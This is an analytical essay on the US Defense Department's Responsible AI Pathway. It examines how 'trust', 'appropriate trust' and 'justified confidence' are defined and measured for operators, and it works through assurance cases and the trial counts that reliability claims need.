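# "Justified confidence" and "appropriate trust" in the US Defense Department's Responsible AI strategy

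## The 2022 strategy and the terms needed to read it

The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway) is the US Department of Defense's plan for putting its ethical principles on artificial intelligence (AI) into practice. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed it, and the department published it in June 2022. Its desired end state is trust, and its goal for operators, the people who use AI systems in military work, is "justified confidence" in those systems. To check whether operators have justified confidence, a commander, tester, congressional auditor or outside researcher would need a way to tell an operator whose confidence rests on good evidence from one who has just got used to the system.

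### From principles to a plan

The CDAO, the office that leads the strategy, dates the work to 2018. Its announcement of the Pathway, *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), cites a National Defense Strategy that called for lawful and ethical use of AI, and an instruction from Congress to write policies on the subject. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, took up the ethical part. It consulted experts in industry, academia and government for 15 months and sent its recommendations to Defense Secretary Mark Esper in October 2019, as the engineering society ASME reported in *Pentagon Adopts Ethical Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* proposed five headings: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department adopted AI Ethical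 Principles under the same headings on February 21, 2020.

"Responsible" requires personnel to use appropriate judgment and care, and to remain answerable for what they build and deploy. "Equitable" requires the department to take deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Traceable" requires that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. "Reliable" requires that each system have explicit, well-defined uses, and that the department test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. "Governable" requires the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves.

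Two of the five principles rely on the word "appropriate" without specifying how much judgment or understanding qualifies. "Reliable" is the most concrete because it ties testing to a stated use, so a good result in one use does not carry over to another. None of the five contains the words "trust" or "confidence".

Hicks used both words in her memorandum of May 26, 2021 (Department of Defense, 2021). She reaffirmed the principles, extended them to every AI capability, from business software to autonomous weapons, and wrote that a trusted ecosystem builds confidence among end users, warfighters and the American public. She also set six "foundational tenets", and the department later organised the Pathway around these priority areas. "RAI" in the tenets' titles stands for Responsible AI, the department's name for its overall approach.

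- RAI Governance: oversight and accountability, both within each part of the department and across it.
- Warfighter Trust: education and training for operators, plus a testing framework that takes in real-time monitoring, "algorithm confidence metrics" and user feedback.
- AI Product and Acquisition Lifecycle: tools, policies and guidance for managing risk while the department develops and buys AI.
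- Requirements Validation: a place for responsible AI in the formal requirements for new systems.
- Responsible AI Ecosystem: cooperation with other agencies, universities, industry and allies, including on international norms.
- AI Workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people with the necessary skills.

Hicks assigned a Responsible AI Working Council to draft the Pathway. Its members were to come from the military departments, the Joint Staff, the Inspector General, the General Counsel, the operational test office and about a dozen other offices. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's hub for AI, was to coordinate the council. Hicks wanted "executable and practical actions" with timelines and, "as applicable", metrics, so the council could list a task with a date but no measure of success. The final text was due within 150 days, by late October 2021, and Hicks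 signed it about eight months after that deadline.

### Who does what

Under its tenets, the Pathway lists 64 numbered tasks, which the department calls lines of effort. Each has one or more offices of primary responsibility and an estimated timeframe, as Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon’s long-awaited ‘Responsible AI’ pathway highlights flexibility, ‘trust’*. For example, one line of effort requires the CDAO and the under secretaries in charge of research and of acquisition to develop a toolkit for people who buy AI. The toolkit should contain evaluation criteria and standard contract clauses, including clauses that let the government test a vendor's product independently and monitor its performance afterwards. A reader can therefore look up who is responsible for each task and roughly when it is due, but not whether the finished work does its job.

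CDAO stands for both the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and that officer's office, which succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022. The office leads the adoption of AI across the department and writes the guidance on responsible use. It originally reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department moved it down a level, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. A January 2026 strategy from the defense secretary makes speed the top priority, but the auditors still took the division of responsibilities from the Pathway.

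The department's components (the military services, the defense agencies and its other large parts) carry out most of the strategy. The CDAO supplies policy, and the components must find their own money and staff for the lines of effort that the Pathway assigns to them. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. With that many, the people who know how a particular system behaves, and how its operators treat it, probably work in a component rather than in the CDAO.

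The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is somewhat separate from both. Congress created the position in 1983, and the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent. The US Code defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". This focus on users makes the office important for any question about operators. A laboratory test can measure how often an algorithm is right, but a field test can also show what ordinary soldiers or analysts do with its output. DOT&E approves test plans, analyses the data independently and reports to the department's leadership and to Congress. It does so only for programs on its oversight list, so an AI tool that is not on the list can reach operators without this check.

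The office has shrunk since the Pathway appeared. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian positions cut from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises an earlier GAO review. Staffing had risen to 45 positions by September 2025. The oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests and cancelled programs. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. GAO's auditors warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though they did not identify a fielded system where this had happened.

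DOT&E's list of duties includes a publicly releasable annual report to Congress. In August 2026, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had pulled all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested in a letter, calling transparency about major weapons one of the office's most important functions. Officials with access can still read test results, but researchers and journalists now have less evidence than in 2022 about whether operators have grounds for their confidence.

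Recent documents also use the name "Department of War". President Trump authorised it as a secondary title in an executive order of September 5, 2025, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, statutory references to the "Department of Defense" remain in force until the law changes. The House voted 216 to 212 in July 2026 for a defense bill that would make the new name law (Freking, 2026, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*). A Senate committee had advanced a similar provision, but the change had not become law by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*.

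### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Hicks described the aim of the Warfighter Trust tenet as "trusted and trustworthy" AI. Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is how dependably the system does what it should, and avoids what it should not do, in its intended use. A third term, reliance, is needed to describe behaviour, namely whether the person acts on the system's output.

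Image analysis shows how much these can differ. Maven, a military AI project that began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) also used systems that scan aerial imagery for targets as its example of what the department's principles would govern. An analyst might receive images in which software of this kind has already labeled 100 objects with terms such as "truck" or "launcher", 90 of them correctly.

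One analyst likes the software and recommends it to colleagues, but still checks every image by eye and files only that reading. This analyst trusts the software without relying on it. A colleague on the next shift thinks the software is poor but has too many images to check, so passes on every label unchanged. The colleague relies on it completely without trusting it, and ten wrong labels go forward. The colleague would look more cautious in a questionnaire, while the first analyst would look more cautious in a log of what each submitted. The software's trustworthiness is the same in both cases. It labels 90 out of 100 of these images correctly, and would perhaps do a good deal worse on images taken at dusk or over snow.

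An observer also cannot learn much from how often analysts accept labels. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Suppose ten of the 100 labels are wrong and an analyst rejects ten. If those are the ten wrong ones, the analyst has done the job perfectly. An analyst who rejects ten at random will, on average, accept nine wrong labels and reject nine correct ones, even though both analysts accept 90 labels. Reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the system performs in the case at hand. To check this, an observer needs to know which labels were correct, and in the field that information often comes late or not at all.

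Each term therefore needs different evidence. An evaluator can measure trust by asking analysts about it, reliance by recording when they rely on the software, and trustworthiness by testing the software on images whose contents are already known. Even if every analyst reports high trust in a survey, the tool may be inaccurate.

The distinction is especially important because the department has a practical interest in trust. According to GAO, the Pathway says responsible AI should help overcome uncertainty and hesitancy and so speed adoption. On that view, more trust is generally better. But the Pathway also refers to "appropriate levels of trust", and for a tool that performs badly in some conditions, the appropriate level may be lower than operators' current level. An official who looked only at how many units had adopted a system could mistake over-reliance for success.

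### The chain from testing to use

Justified confidence is, roughly, confidence in a claim about a system when evidence and argument support that claim. To get from justified confidence to good decisions in the field, the department needs every step in a series to succeed. Hicks had already included most of these steps in the one sentence on Warfighter Trust.

In the image analyst's case, testers would gather evidence by running the software on known images and recording where it errs. Somebody then has to argue from those results to a claim about the analyst's task, since 90 correct labels out of 100 over desert in daylight support confidence in desert daylight work and little else. The analyst was not present at the tests, so training has to explain both the claim and its limits. Reliance then means that the analyst accepts the good labels and overrules the bad ones under the workload of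 a real shift. Monitoring has to continue because an adversary may change its camouflage or the developers may update the model, after which the original evidence no longer describes the system in use. Analysts send error reports back to the testers as new evidence.

Any one of these steps can fail even when the others are sound. A carefully tested tool may go to an analyst whose course covered only which buttons to press, and an analyst who knows the tool's weak spots may still accept all its output at the end of a night shift. An office that tracks only one step, such as by counting completed courses, would learn very little about either problem.

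## What the strategy says about trust and justified confidence

The Pathway calls trust the department's "desired end state" for responsible AI. It says that without trust, warfighters and leaders will not use AI effectively, and the American public will not support its continued use. It also qualifies the term, referring to "appropriate levels of trust" and "justifiably trusted systems", and sets operators the goal of "justified confidence". To judge whether the department is making progress toward these goals, an evaluator would need to know whose trust the Pathway means and what would make that trust appropriate.

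The word "trust" had already spread through US policy on AI by then. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) date the emphasis on operator trust to the department's 2018 AI strategy. Yosef Razin was at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the department, and Kristen Alexander was at DOT&E. They also report 132 mentions of trust in the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body. They cite more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology, and suspect that such a common word may be impossible to define technically.

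### Who should trust what

In 2021 remarks that Razin and Alexander quote, Hicks said that operators should come to trust the outputs of AI systems, commanders should trust the "legal, ethical, and moral foundations" of explainable AI, and the American people should trust the values that the department has built into every application.

When the department released the Pathway in 2022, she added international partners to the groups listed in her 2021 Department of Defense memorandum, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). The table below lists each group and the means that the department's documents offer for winning its trust. The Warfighter Trust tenet explicitly lists the means for operators. The means for the other groups are inferred from the subjects of the tenets.

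| Who should trust | What they should trust | What should produce the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | The outputs of AI systems | Education and training; a testing framework with real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics and user feedback |
| Commanders and other leaders | The legal, ethical and moral foundations of AI | Governance, oversight and testing against the ethical principles |
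| The American public | The values built into each application | Oversight, accountability and monitoring after fielding |
| Allies and international partners | The department as a responsible user of AI | Cooperation and shared norms |
| Developers and other AI staff | No separate object; the workforce tenet asks for "appropriate understanding" | Workforce training and ways to report concerns |

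These groups need different evidence. An error rate can help an image analyst decide whether to accept a label, but a voter or an allied government would learn almost nothing from it about whether the department uses the software lawfully. The groups' interests can also conflict. Razin and Alexander point out that making an algorithm fairer often reduces its performance somewhat, and that a trade-off acceptable to the public may be unacceptable to operators or commanders. The department could then gain trust in one group and lose it in another, so no single number could show whether it had reached its end state.

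Razin and Alexander read the department's policy as implying that it achieves trust once it meets its ethical principles. On that reading, testers could get round the problem by checking systems against the principles, without asking anyone about trust. Stanton and Jensen (2021) rejected that inference in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. They argued that users differ in personality, experience and technical skill, so some will distrust a system that meets every requirement. They held that a system's trustworthiness affects a user's trust only to the extent that the user perceives it.

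### "Appropriate" and "justified"

The Responsible AI strategy ties "appropriate" trust to the conditions in which the department deploys a system, so an analyst might be right to trust image-labeling software more on images of desert than on images of snow.

"Justifiably trusted" concerns a person's grounds for trust, and someone can have the right level of trust on bad grounds. Suppose an analyst trusts the software exactly as much as its accuracy merits, but only because a friend praised it. The level of trust is appropriate by luck, and an evaluator who only compared trust with accuracy would pass this analyst. Another analyst has studied a sound test report on desert images and then receives images of snow without being told of the change. This analyst had good grounds but now trusts the software too much, which an evaluator who only checked training records would miss.

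Calibration applies to trust as well as to reliance. Razin and Alexander argue that people should trust a system only as much as it is trustworthy. This rule makes the meaning of "appropriate" clearer, but it does not provide a common scale for measuring trust and trustworthiness. If an analyst rates their trust in the software at 5 out of 7 in a survey, and the software is 90% accurate in a test, there is no obvious way to tell whether the two levels match.

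The Patriot air-defense system is a serious example of trust extending beyond the conditions in which a system was tested. Razin and Alexander report that Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. In both cases the operators had time to examine the tracks, conclude that they were not missiles and stop the engagement. By Razin and Alexander's account, they did not because they had been trained to trust the system when it reported something unusual.

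Before the war, the Army had tested Patriot with a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. The war then involved tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features the tests had not included. Operators thus had good evidence that Patriot could hit missiles but much weaker evidence that it could recognise a friendly aircraft. Razin and Alexander also stress that many other factors contributed to the deaths, so several changes besides better-placed trust might have prevented them.

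### What the drafters added in 2022

The Warfighter Trust tenet has a description and a goal. The description repeats Hicks's 2021 memorandum word for word, including its commitment to "ensure warfighter trust". The goal, written in 2022, adds the phrase "justified confidence", which does not appear in the memorandum. *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (Smith, 2022), a slide presentation, summarizes the goal as operators gaining familiarity and proficiency with the technology and so achieving justified confidence in it. Carol Smith was a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which was helping the CDAO with several workplans.

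The new goal is more demanding than the old description. A persuasive course that left operators enthusiastic about a mediocre tool would arguably "ensure warfighter trust", but it would not give them justified confidence, because they would lack good reasons for that confidence. However, the only means given in the goal are familiarity and proficiency, and an analyst can use software quickly and comfortably for years without learning how often it is wrong. The testing framework appears only in the description, so a reader has to combine the two to see where the justification should come from. The goal also does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

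A month after the Pathway appeared, CDAO's information sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) used the phrase differently. In it, the test team promised to "provide justified confidence" that AI-enabled systems meet requirements and support missions through ethical action. Here testers give others confidence in a particular claim about a system, whereas the tenet's goal is for operators to achieve confidence in AI in general themselves. The testers' usage is closer to the phrase's origin in engineering standards for systems assurance.

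These uses are compatible if testers first establish what a system can do and operators then learn it. But they would lead to different checks, and the department could pass either one and fail the other. An auditor who followed the information sheet would ask for the test results and the argument built on them, while one who followed the tenet's goal would interview or observe operators.

### The glossary entry on trust

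The Pathway gave two definitions of trustworthiness in its glossary entry on "Trust" and stated that testable definitions were still a work in progress. It also stated that there was "currently no method to measure user trust in AI", although the department had adopted trust as its end state.

Both definitions also appear in Stanton and Jensen's draft for NIST, which took them from engineering standards. Under one, a computer system is trustworthy if "reliance can be justifiably placed on the service it delivers". Under the other, trustworthiness is an item's "ability to perform as and when required". Stanton and Jensen thought the performance-based definition encouraged engineers to list the characteristics a system must have and work out how to measure them. The reliance-based definition is harder to test because a tester must first decide what justifies reliance.

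The sentence about user trust is not in the draft, and its origin is unclear. Stanton and Jensen described evidence against its claim. In experiments, some from the 1990s, operators of automated systems could report how much they trusted the automation. Their reports changed in sensible ways with the system's properties and correlated with how much they used it. Researchers therefore had at least one method for measuring user trust in automation long before 2022, although AI might need a different one.

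NIST itself treated whether trust could be measured as unsettled. It announced the draft under a headline about a proposed method for evaluating user trust, then asked whether trust could "be quantified and measured". On the project's web page, *AI User Trust*, NIST hoped that further research would settle how precisely trust could be measured.

The proposed method was a formula. Stanton and Jensen multiplied a user's general tendency to trust AI by the trustworthiness that the user perceives in a particular system and setting. They split perceived trustworthiness into the experience of using the system and a judgment of its technical qualities. For the technical part, they listed nine characteristics, including accuracy, security and explainability, and defined the score as:

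perceived technical trustworthiness = the sum, over the nine characteristics, of pertinence × sufficiency

Pertinence is how much a characteristic matters to the user, as a share of the total for all nine. Sufficiency is the characteristic's measured value divided by the risk of the situation, on a scale from 1 to 10.

Stanton and Jensen's worked example compares a doctor using a diagnostic system with a student using a music recommender. Both systems are 90% accurate. The doctor gives accuracy 9 of the 65 points awarded across nine characteristics, or about 14% (Stanton and Jensen give 12%, an arithmetic slip). Risk is 10, the maximum, so sufficiency is 0.9 divided by 10, or 0.09, and accuracy adds about 0.012 to the doctor's score. The student gives accuracy 9 of 44 points, or about 20%. Risk is 2, so sufficiency is 0.45 and accuracy adds about 0.092 to the student's score, more than seven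 times as much.

The formula captures the idea that the same performance should earn less trust when more is at stake. It was far from ready for measuring trust, since Stanton and Jensen made up the users and numbers for illustration and left open how to rate risk, pertinence and sufficiency. Oddly, a system with perfect marks on all nine characteristics would score only 0.1 out of 1 at the maximum risk of 10, so a doctor could never trust even a flawless system very much. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023 and later moved on to research on measuring user trust.

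The glossary's sentence is therefore a fair description of what NIST could offer in 2022, but too sweeping for the field as a whole. Two years later Razin and Alexander wrote that trust "can be measured" and counted more than 60 surveys for measuring it. They also found that the surveys varied widely in reliability, validity and usability, and recommended that organisations create and validate new ones where none suited their work. It would have been easier to defend the narrower claim that the department had no agreed and validated method for measuring trust in its own AI systems.

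### Metrics for "trustworthiness and confidence"

Under the same tenet, line of effort 2.1.2 requires metrics for "trustworthiness and confidence". At first sight, these are measurements that the department's own glossary described as unavailable.

The drafters called testable definitions of trustworthiness a work in progress, and a strategy can reasonably order officials to finish such work, so there is no real conflict here. The work has continued since. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) somewhat changed the list of nine characteristics NIST had used in 2021, replacing "accuracy" with "valid and reliable" and "objectivity" with "fair with harmful bias managed". NIST is now revising the framework that contains the newer list. In the department, *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025), which presents work for the office that oversees developmental testing (testing while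 a system is still being built), proposes a repeatable process based on measurable recommendations for how developers build AI-enabled systems. The recommendations could help a tester plan, but good development practice is only indirect evidence of how a finished system will perform.

Whether the order for confidence metrics contradicts the glossary depends on whose confidence the drafters meant. The tenet's description refers to "algorithm confidence metrics", the numbers a model attaches to its outputs. Developers can compute those without asking operators anything. Testers can also state how confident they are that a system meets a requirement, for example by putting a margin of error on its accuracy. Under either meaning, the department could carry out line of effort 2.1.2 even if nobody could measure user trust.

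If the drafters meant the operator's own confidence, the contradiction is much harder to avoid. An operator's confidence in a system is very close to trust in it, so a method that measured one would largely measure the other. This meaning also fits the tenet's goal best, since the goal concerns operators. The drafters may have hoped that researchers would develop a method in time. In that case, the glossary entry described the starting point in 2022, and the line of effort was an order to improve on it.

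Under the more convenient readings, a team could deliver model confidence scores and accuracy figures, report the task as complete, and still be unable to tell whether any operator had justified confidence.

### Adoption and well-placed trust

The drafters' interest in faster adoption gives the department a reason to want more trust, whether or not the trust is well placed.

Suppose labeling software is right 90% of the time by day and 60% at night. Analysts who learn this should rely on it less at night. Their trust would be better placed, but they would use the software less, and an official tracking adoption would see a setback. If the analysts instead accepted every label, adoption would look excellent, even though 40% of the night-time labels would be wrong.

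Razin and Alexander warn the department against designing systems to maximise trust, because this would produce over-trust. They add that vendors and contractors have an interest in maximising it. Their main example is Tesla, which topped a ranking of public trust in makers of autonomous vehicles in early 2022, while its cars accounted for 91% of crashes related to self-driving. The comparison does not show that excessive trust caused the crashes, and Tesla's share of them depends partly on how many of its cars are on the road, as Razin and Alexander acknowledge. Their point about incentives does not depend on the crash figures, since a company that teaches customers the limits of its product may sell less of it.

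The Pathway repeatedly qualifies trust as appropriate or justified, which would make little sense if the goal were as much trust as possible. The CDAO's test team likewise wrote of building "appropriate" trust among warfighters and the public by monitoring systems after they are fielded. Too little trust is also a problem, because operators who ignore a good tool waste effort and may make worse decisions. A department that finds them doing so has a legitimate reason to want more trust.

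Adoption and calibration also conflict less over the long term. Razin and Alexander describe trust in technology as brittle, in that users may never want to deploy a system again after a serious failure. An official who wants operators to keep using a tool for ten years should therefore want them to know its weaknesses from the start.

Another defense is that a strategy may state aims and leave the measures to later guidance. Hicks had asked for metrics only "as applicable". *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the department's ethical principles "not quite sufficient" for implementation and described the Pathway as the next step towards specific guidance. On this view, nobody should expect a 47-page plan to settle a question that psychologists and engineers were still studying.

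These replies are convincing about what the drafters intended, but less so about how officials will behave in the meantime. Officials can already count the units that use a system, but they cannot tell whether those units' trust is appropriate until someone develops a measure and collects the data. Razin and Alexander also note that leaders often feel pressure for particular programs to succeed, and may commit more resources after repeated failures. Since January 2026 the department's top priority for AI has been speed, which probably adds to that pressure. Even officials who accept the goal of appropriate trust could manage for adoption instead, because they can measure it now.

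### Whether "trust" is the right word

Another objection is that "trust" is the wrong word for an attitude to machines. Trust between people usually includes an expectation of goodwill, and a person who lets us down may have betrayed us. A tool such as a rifle can't betray anyone when it fails, so the critics would say that "reliance" is enough to describe our attitude to it.

The philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks took a more qualified position in *Trust but Verify* (2018), an article on autonomous weapons. They argued that one type of trust requires only predictability or reliability, so it suits any artifact. But a weapon that deserves to be called autonomous, they argued, will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. Warfighters would need the deeper trust people have in one another, which depends on understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions.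 Roff and Danks saw no way for warfighters to develop this trust under the department's existing practices for buying weapons, training people and deploying systems.

If they are right, more test results would not be enough for the most autonomous weapons, because no set of tests could make them predictable. The argument is weaker for software that labels trucks in photographs, because the software has a narrow range of outputs and testers can measure its error rate in each condition where analysts will use it.

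Psychologists have a practical reason to keep the word "trust". Stanton and Jensen reviewed experiments in which people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and disclosed information in return when the computers did, even through a simple text interface. People may thus apply social habits to machines whether or not those habits are appropriate. Many also expect automation to be flawless, so an error by a machine can damage trust more than the same error by a person. An evaluator who recorded only reliance would see that operators abandoned a system after one mistake, but wouldn't learn why.

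Razin and Alexander distinguish trust in someone's or something's competence, trust that it will respect laws and norms, and trust that it shares one's goals. An operator who trusts the output of labeling software is mainly trusting its competence, which testers can examine directly. Commanders and the public care more about lawfulness and values, and for those they are trusting the people who build, buy and use the software, so the ordinary meaning of trust fits well. For operators, "justified confidence" is the better term, because an analyst can be confident that software labels trucks correctly in daylight without attributing any goodwill to it.

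## Justified confidence as a term of engineering assurance

"Justified confidence" had an exact meaning in engineering before the Pathway set it as a goal for operators. It meant confidence in one stated claim about a system, for a limited time and under listed conditions. Engineers who use the term this way can often say how much evidence a claim needs, sometimes down to the number of trials.

### From a standard to a strategy

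The phrase "justified confidence" comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, a joint international standard. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A note adds that assurance is, by definition, about a claim, so an engineer who reports justified confidence in a system has to state what the system will do.

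In the standard, a claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property of the system and on how uncertain that property may be. It applies for a certain time under stated conditions. "This software finds at least 95% of vehicles in daytime desert video until its next update" could be the core of a claim, but "This software is trustworthy" would not qualify.

According to the standard, people generally need such grounds before they depend on a system, and the more they depend on it, the stronger the grounds should be. The standard gives the phrase a clear structure but sets no threshold for when confidence is justified. It also does not explain how to measure any particular property, and it excludes services that are operated and managed continuously.

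The National Security Commission on AI brought the term "justified confidence" into defense policy in March 2021. Chapter 7 of its final report, summarised in the Commission's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, requires agencies to develop and field AI with justified confidence. The chapter's first footnote credits the 2019 edition of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, which was replaced in December 2025 by an edition that mainly revises definitions. The Commission asked "how much confidence in the machine is enough" in a given circumstance and left the answer to the people using the system. It also judged that testing methods for older systems were insufficient for AI and that agencies lacked common metrics for trustworthiness.

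The Pathway followed 15 months later. It probably took the phrase from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, since one of its arguments is very close to the Commission's. The Commission warned that if AI systems routinely failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, Congress would not fund them and the public would not support them. The Pathway makes a similar prediction but attributes the problem to a lack of trust instead of poor performance.

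Other defense writers have since used the phrase in both ways. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) came from a workshop held in September 2022 by a board that advises on Army research. Another National Academies report discusses justified confidence, along with trust, assurance and trustworthiness, as concepts that help win end users' support for fielded systems. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) is closer to the engineers' usage. It makes justified confidence a test that a military AI system must pass before deployment, and defines it by evidence that the system performs reliably within acceptable risk.

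### Building an assurance case

Engineers use an assurance case to set out their grounds for confidence in a system. It consists of a claim, evidence and an argument that connects the two. They might write one for a hypothetical detector that draws a box around each vehicle in drone video so that an analyst can count traffic on supply roads.

The team starts with the claim that version 3 of the detector will mark at least 95% of vehicles in daytime video of desert roads, filmed with the drone's current camera from between 1,000 and 2,000 metres. The claim holds for six months or until somebody changes the software. Each detail narrows what the team has to show and lets a commander see which uses the case doesn't cover, such as night flights.

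Next the team breaks the claim into smaller ones that it can check separately. In this example there are four:

- The detector marked enough of the vehicles in the test video.
- The test video resembles what drones will film on real missions.
- The people who prepared the test correctly identified every vehicle in it.
- The version in the test is the version on the drones.

The team then collects evidence for each of these. Test results support only the claim about vehicles marked in the test. Flight records show when and where crews filmed the video, a second group of analysts can check the identifications, and comparing the software files can confirm the version. Evidence under the standard may include inspections, simulations and audits as well as tests.

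The argument explains why all this supports the main claim. The team might argue that it drew the clips at random from last year's missions and that next season's missions will use the same roads, camera and altitudes, so the detector should do about as well on them. Without this step, a good test score gives a commander no reason to expect the same performance next season.

Finally, a reviewer looks for mistakes. Under the standard, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true when its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The reviewer may find that crews filmed all the clips in summer, while the next missions are in winter, when vehicles cast long shadows. The argument is then still valid but not sound, because one premise is false. The evidence is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim about the next six months. The team can film more video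 in winter or restrict the claim to summer.

A finished assurance case can show that the detector finds 95% of vehicles, but someone still has to decide whether 95% is enough for the mission. The standard calls the person or organisation responsible for approving a system the "approval authority".

### The authority's confidence and the operator's reliance

David Tate's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* centers its account of assurance on this authority. Tate wrote the paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses in April 2021, more than a year before the Pathway appeared. He argued that treating trust in AI as a single thing was not useful, because different people need different things from a system.

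He calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions. The first two are that, when people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things. The third is that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. The drone detector would have to find vehicles, avoid drawing boxes around rocks, and work in such a way that analysts usually catch its mistakes.

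The condition about people makes Tate's definition more demanding than one based on the machine alone. A self-driving car fails this condition if it suddenly needs its driver to act after hours of boredom, however well it drives the rest of the time, because people are bad at monitoring a task they are not engaged in. Tate also cites AI for reading medical images, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, it raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One proposed explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. If so, even a test with real users can overstate how well a system will work in practice.

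A system can meet all three conditions without anyone knowing that it does. Tate compares this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. He calls a system assured only when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The confidence they need depends on the possible benefits and harms.

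Tate quotes a 2020 report by Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz, who wrote that the goal of testing should be to build trust with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who delegates tasks to it. Tate replies that these are two very different needs. In his view, the commander needs assurance, while the operator needs appropriate reliance, which depends on testing but also on the interface, training and familiarity with the system.

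The Pathway applies "justified confidence", the authority's term, to the operator, and this loses some useful distinctions. The authority makes one decision about a whole category of use, such as whether analysts may use the detector on desert roads by day. A 95% detection rate is useful for that decision. The analyst has to decide whether the detector has missed anything in the clip on the screen, and the overall rate is little help with that. An analyst could have justified confidence in the 95% claim, accept every result as complete, and overlook one vehicle in 20.

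The change also makes it less clear who should stop a system with too little evidence behind it. An authority can refuse permission or order more tests, but an analyst on shift usually can't. A goal addressed to operators in general does not identify who must decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The Pathway's goal is also less useful in practice. If analysts ignore a good detector, Tate's approach would lead an evaluator to check the interface and the training as well as the test results, but the Pathway's goal mentions only familiarity and proficiency.

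The drafters have a reasonable defense. Under the standard, "stakeholders" need grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and an operator clearly depends on one. Operators can also have justified confidence secondhand, as a pilot does in an aircraft that engineers have certified. Tate himself ends by saying that "people" should have justified confidence in government AI, without restricting this to authorities.

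On this reading the goal makes sense, but an operator's confidence can only be as well founded as the account of the evidence that the authority passes on. An analyst who hears "it's 95% accurate", but not that the figure applies to daylight and desert conditions, is missing most of the claim. Browne and Bailey allow for this gap by assessing human readiness, which includes training and users' understanding of a system's limits, as a separate criterion, though they hold that both operators and leaders need well-founded trust.

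### How many trials a claim needs

A tester can calculate how much evidence is enough for a simple claim such as the detector's. Suppose each trial is a clip that contains one vehicle. The detector succeeds if it marks the vehicle and fails otherwise.

If the detector's true reliability were exactly 95%, its chance of succeeding in all of n independent trials would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59. So if the detector succeeds in 59 out of 59 trials, either its reliability is above 95% or the team got a lucky result that had less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that reliability is at least 95%.

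In general, a test without failures needs enough trials to satisfy:

reliabilityⁿ ≤ 1 − confidence

For 99% reliability at the same confidence, 0.99ⁿ has to fall to 0.05 or less, which takes 299 trials. Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes about ten times as many trials, so demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes nearly 3,000.

If the team allows one failure, it must add the probability of exactly one failure, n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, to the probability of none. The total drops below 5% at 93 trials. If the team allows two failures, it needs 124 trials.

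| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a detector with 99% reliability passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% reliable | 0 | 59 | 55% |
| At least 95% reliable | 1 | 93 | 76% |
| At least 95% reliable | 2 | 124 | 87% |
| At least 99% reliable | 0 | 299 | 5% |

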